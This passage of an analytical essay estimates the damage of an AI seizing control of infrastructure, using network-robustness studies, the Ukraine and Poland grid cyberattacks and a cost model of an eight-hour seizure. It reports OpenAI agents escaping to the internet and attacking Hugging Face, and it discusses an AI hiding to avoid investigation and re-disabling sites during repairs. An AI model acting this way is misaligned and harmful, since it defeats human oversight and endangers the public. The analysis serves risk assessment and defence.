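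Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks this is a mistake. In his example, each generation has an unknown chance P of a supervolcanic eruption, and life has a known chance q of surviving each one. Someone in generation n looks back and counts k eruptions. The chance of that history is

(chance of k eruptions in n generations, given P) × q^k

The second factor doesn't depend on P, so it can't favour a high eruption rate over a low one. The best estimate of P is still k ÷ n, as for a coin that landed heads k times in n throws. Survivors tend to see fewer eruptions than the true rate would produce, but their long survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and the two effects cancel out.

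Thomas's example assumes a constant rate and a long record. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, applied similar reasoning to real data. If the annual risk of extinction is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million. They also tested four models of survivor bias. In the simplest, the bias changed their limits on the risk by less than a factor of two. The bias made the record useless only if our ancestors needed a fixed time, almost as long as the record, to become capable of science, which they considered implausible.

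Survivor bias matters even less for cascades, because a blackout that destroyed one country would leave others to report it. The short record is a bigger problem, because countries have depended on large power grids for only about a century. If the annual chance of a cascade that ended civilisation were 1%, there would still be a 37% chance of getting through a century without one, so a century of survival can't rule that risk out. AI agents capable of a partial seizure have a far shorter history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues warn that the limits they calculated may not hold for risks our ancestors did not face. The precedents are therefore useful only to the extent that an AI would cause the same kind of disturbance, and the disturbance it caused might differ in four ways.

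### Choosing important parts

Accidents strike more or less at random, but an AI might choose what to disable. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, by Albert, Jeong and Barabási, compared random and targeted removal of nodes in simulated networks of 10,000 nodes, measuring the average number of steps between two nodes. In a network with a few highly connected hubs, removing 5% of nodes at random made no difference, but removing the best-connected 5% doubled the average. On a map of the 6,209 networks that then made up the internet, removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it. Where links were spread evenly, random and targeted removal did about the same damage.

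*Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* examines whether this "Achilles' heel" exists in the internet's physical routers. Hubs create this weakness only if they are positioned where the rest of the network depends on them. In the more realistic power-grid simulations by Hines and colleagues, losing the ten busiest nodes blacked out 3.6 times as much demand as losing ten random ones. That is a large difference, though much smaller than the simplest network models suggest. Hines and colleagues infer that protecting the busiest substations would probably be a cost-effective defence.

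Protecting hubs helps less when networks depend on each other. In *Robustness of interdependent networks under targeted attack*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2010) modelled networks with hubs and an average of four links per node, and removed the least connected nodes first. A single network held together until almost all its nodes were removed, but a pair of interdependent networks collapsed after one lost about 54% of its nodes, because a node with few links in one network may support a hub in the other. *The robust-yet-fragile nature of interdependent networks* (2014) also modelled overloads, and found that making hubs depend on other hubs protected interdependent networks against random failure but not against attack.

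To exploit such weaknesses, an AI would have to know what depends on what, and even governments often lack that information. The AI might also not be trying to cause damage. But hubs tend to hold the most computing power, money and passwords, so an AI looking for resources might end up in one anyway.

### What happened in Ukraine and Poland

People have already attacked power grids through computers, choosing their targets and preparing for months. On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies, according to a joint report by E-ISAC, an industry body that shares information on threats, and SANS, a security training institute. It was the first blackout known to result from a cyberattack. Hunton's *NERC report highlights lessons learned from Ukraine electric utility cyber attack* describes how the attackers spent about six months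 on reconnaissance without being detected, then launched attacks that began within 30 minutes of one another.

Most customers had power again in under six hours (Kessler, *Lessons Learned from the Power Outage in Ukraine*, 2016). Staff had to go to the substations and operate them by hand (CCDCOE, *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*). The attackers had also erased much of the companies' data, which slowed the investigation (eWeek, *Hackers infiltrated Ukrainian power grid months before cyber attack*).

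A second attack cut power to part of Kyiv shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016. The power was back by 1:05 a.m., according to C4ISRNET's *How a power grid got hacked* (2017). At first, engineers could not tell whether the cause was an equipment failure or an attack. Losing the substation could have caused cascading blackouts across the city, but it did not.

The attack on Poland on 29 December 2025 was broader. *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by the national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, describes attacks on more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant that supplies heat to the homes of almost half a million customers. The attackers aimed only to destroy, and they struck during snow and cold weather. In August, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that they had also targeted a second heat and power plant. Investigators needed more than three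 months to discover this.

The attacks did not affect the generation or distribution of energy, according to Help Net Security's *Poland’s energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026). But The Record's *Poland says it repelled major cyberattack on power grid, blames Russia* quotes a Polish minister as saying that the country had come "very close to a blackout". Without knowing how close it came, we can't tell how much of the outcome was luck.

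These cases are the best evidence that choosing targets does not guarantee a large cascade. Skilled attackers with time to prepare caused outages of about one hour and six hours in two cases, and no outage in Poland. But there are only three cases, and the attackers may not have been trying to do as much damage as possible. CCDCOE thinks the 2015 attack was most likely a test.

### Acting in several sectors at once

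An AI could run many copies of itself and disturb power, payments and telephones on the same day. In the two-network model, this matters less than one might expect. With four links per node, a pair of random networks collapses after losing about 39% of the nodes in one of them. Huang, Gao and colleagues also worked out what happens when both networks lose nodes at the same time. If p is the share that survives in each and k is the average number of links, the pair collapses when

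k × p² = 2.4554

With k = 4, each network has to lose about 22% of its nodes, or a little under 20% if better-connected nodes are more likely to fail. Random losses of 22% in each network break up 39% of partnerships, as does a 39% loss in one network, so the damage adds up, with no extra effect from being simultaneous.

However, the model leaves out repair, where a simultaneous disturbance could do much more harm. France and Morocco could help restart Spain's grid because their own grids were still working. Engineers need electricity to repair the telephone network and telephones to repair the grid, and both repairs need fuel, which has to be paid for.

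The attack in Poland shows that attackers can strike dozens of sites in one day, but nearly all of those sites were in one sector. No known attack has deliberately disabled several of a country's essential sectors at the same time. An error by a software supplier that those sectors share could have the same effect without any planning, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did in 2024.

### Adapting during repairs

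A storm doesn't notice the repair crews, but an intruder might. If an AI keeps disabling sites while people repair them, then

days to repair everything = sites out of service ÷ (sites repaired per day − sites disabled again per day)

If 50 sites are out of service and crews repair ten a day, the work takes five days. If the AI disables five repaired sites each day, the work takes ten days. If it disables ten a day, crews can't finish until they remove the AI.

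The 2015 attackers tried to delay repairs by wiping servers, according to SC Magazine's *First major blackout caused by hackers likely due to malware says SANS*. Staff could bypass the computers, so the wiping did not keep the power off for long. OpenAI's agents are weaker evidence to the contrary, since they reached the internet three days after engineers took their compromised software service offline.

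Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that software agents could keep going longer than physical weapons because they can copy themselves, while a drone that escapes control runs out of fuel or ammunition. But copies of a capable AI need a lot of computing power, which defenders can cut off. Dubber and Lazar also acknowledge that there is no public evidence of anyone deploying a fully autonomous cyber weapon, and that deciding what to do once inside a system was the weakest part of the technology when they wrote.

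By definition, no AI is left to adapt once an episode is contained. The AI's ability to adapt therefore mainly affects how long containment takes and how much the AI leaves behind for people to find.

### Copies that fail alike

A thousand people usually make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. A thousand copies of one model may make the same mistake at the same time. If ρ is the correlation between any two copies' errors, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, the errors of n copies average out only as well as those of

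n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, a thousand copies are equivalent to about ten. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on shared models, but offer no measurements.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) explores what might happen in an electricity network where AI agents buy and sell power. The agents could copy one another's trades and make prices swing, or learn to keep prices high without any agreement. These are scenarios, and the researchers describe the field as only just beginning. OpenAI's agents provide more direct evidence, since more than 90% of those active on their message board quickly joined the attack on Hugging Face. But they were also reading one another's messages, so the figure doesn't show whether they joined because they were similar or because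 they persuaded one another.

Similarity can also help defenders, because a method that detects or stops one copy should work on the others. But when defenders rely on similar models themselves, whatever stops one may stop the rest, as Hugging Face's staff found when several commercial models blocked their requests.

### Why an AI might do less damage

An AI seeking resources has a reason to keep them working. Computers are useless to it without electricity, and stolen money is worth little if nobody can make payments. An AI trying to stay hidden also has a reason to avoid outages that would prompt an investigation. OpenAI's agents fit this pattern, since they used Hugging Face's systems without taking its services down.

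The argument is persuasive for deliberate sabotage but weaker for accidents, because the same agents had overloaded an internal service a few days earlier. It also doesn't apply to an AI built to cause damage. Dubber and Lazar think governments have an incentive to build agents aimed at electricity, fuel and water, because they could coerce other countries by threatening those services.

Physical safeguards are more dependable. Many relays will disconnect a line or a generator regardless of commands from the control room, and staff in Ukraine could still work switches by hand. But relays protect equipment better than they protect service. In the Iberian blackout, they disconnected one power station after another. Hand operation requires staff who know how to do it, so it may be less effective in a more automated grid. Dubber and Lazar recommend keeping non-digital backups for this reason.

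Defenders have AI too, and it greatly sped up Hugging Face's analysis of the July intrusion. But they have to keep a service running while they look for the intruder, so faster analysis does not remove all of the intruder's advantage. AI may help least with work such as driving to a substation or rebuilding trust in a bank's records.

### An eight-hour seizure in two cases

To see how these factors combine, suppose an AI takes control of a software service that grid operators, banks and delivery firms in an invented country all use. The country produces $5 billion of goods and services a day, or about $1.8 trillion a year. Both cases assume that people remove the AI after eight hours and it does not return, that no large equipment is destroyed, and that neighbouring countries are unaffected and can help. They also assume firms never make up lost work, which overstates the cost.

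In the mild case, the records are intact. The software service recovers 12 hours after the AI is gone, about as long as AWS took in 2025 after engineers had fixed the trigger. One customer in 20 loses power for six hours, the length of the 2015 outage in Ukraine. Banks make the delayed payments the next day, with central-bank loans for those short of cash, and firms rely on their inventories.

In the severe case, the AI has left false records, and people need ten days to work out which records and machines they can trust, as long as Maersk took to rebuild its computers. The whole country loses power for 16 hours, roughly as long as Spain did. Banks freeze most payments until the checks are done. Inventories run out, and disruption spreading through supply chains doubles the total loss, as it did in the estimates for Japan's 2011 earthquake.

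| Step | Mild case | Days of output lost | Severe case | Days of output lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 10% of output lost for 20 hours | 0.08 | 10% lost for 10 days | 1.0 |
| Power | 5% lost for 6 hours | 0.01 | All output lost for 16 hours | 0.7 |
| Payments | Paid a day late | 0 | 20% lost for 10 days | 2.0 |
| Supply | Stocks last | 0 | Loss doubles | 3.7 |
| Total | | about 0.1 | | about 7.3 |

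The mild case costs about $500 million, which would make it a Deviation on the Playbook's scale. The severe case costs about $37 billion, or 2% of the country's annual output, and would be a Bounded loss of control. That is still less than a twentieth of Carlsmith's trillion dollars. The blackout would probably also cause deaths, perhaps one or two hundred if the country were like Spain in April, and more in a cold winter.

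The 10% and 20% figures are guesses. The 20% figure, for payments, is especially uncertain because no modern economy has lost most of its payments for ten days. When a strike closed Ireland's main banks for about six months in 1970, people kept trading by passing cheques to one another, which suggests that 20% may be too high. But far fewer people now have cheques or know their shopkeepers.

The time needed for checking matters most among the assumptions that differ between the two cases. If checking took one day instead of ten in the severe case, so that stocks lasted, the total would fall from 7.3 days of output to about one. Replacing the national blackout with the mild one would reduce it only to six. If the AI had control for 24 hours instead of eight and all other durations stayed the same, the total would rise by less than half a day.

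Both cases assume that the AI did no lasting damage to equipment, and that assumption could matter even more. If the AI had destroyed equipment and left the country 3% short of its normal output for two years, the country would lose another 22 days' output from that alone, three times the total in the severe case. The attacks in Ukraine and Poland caused no damage on that scale. Even after such damage, neighbouring countries could still send food, fuel and engineers.
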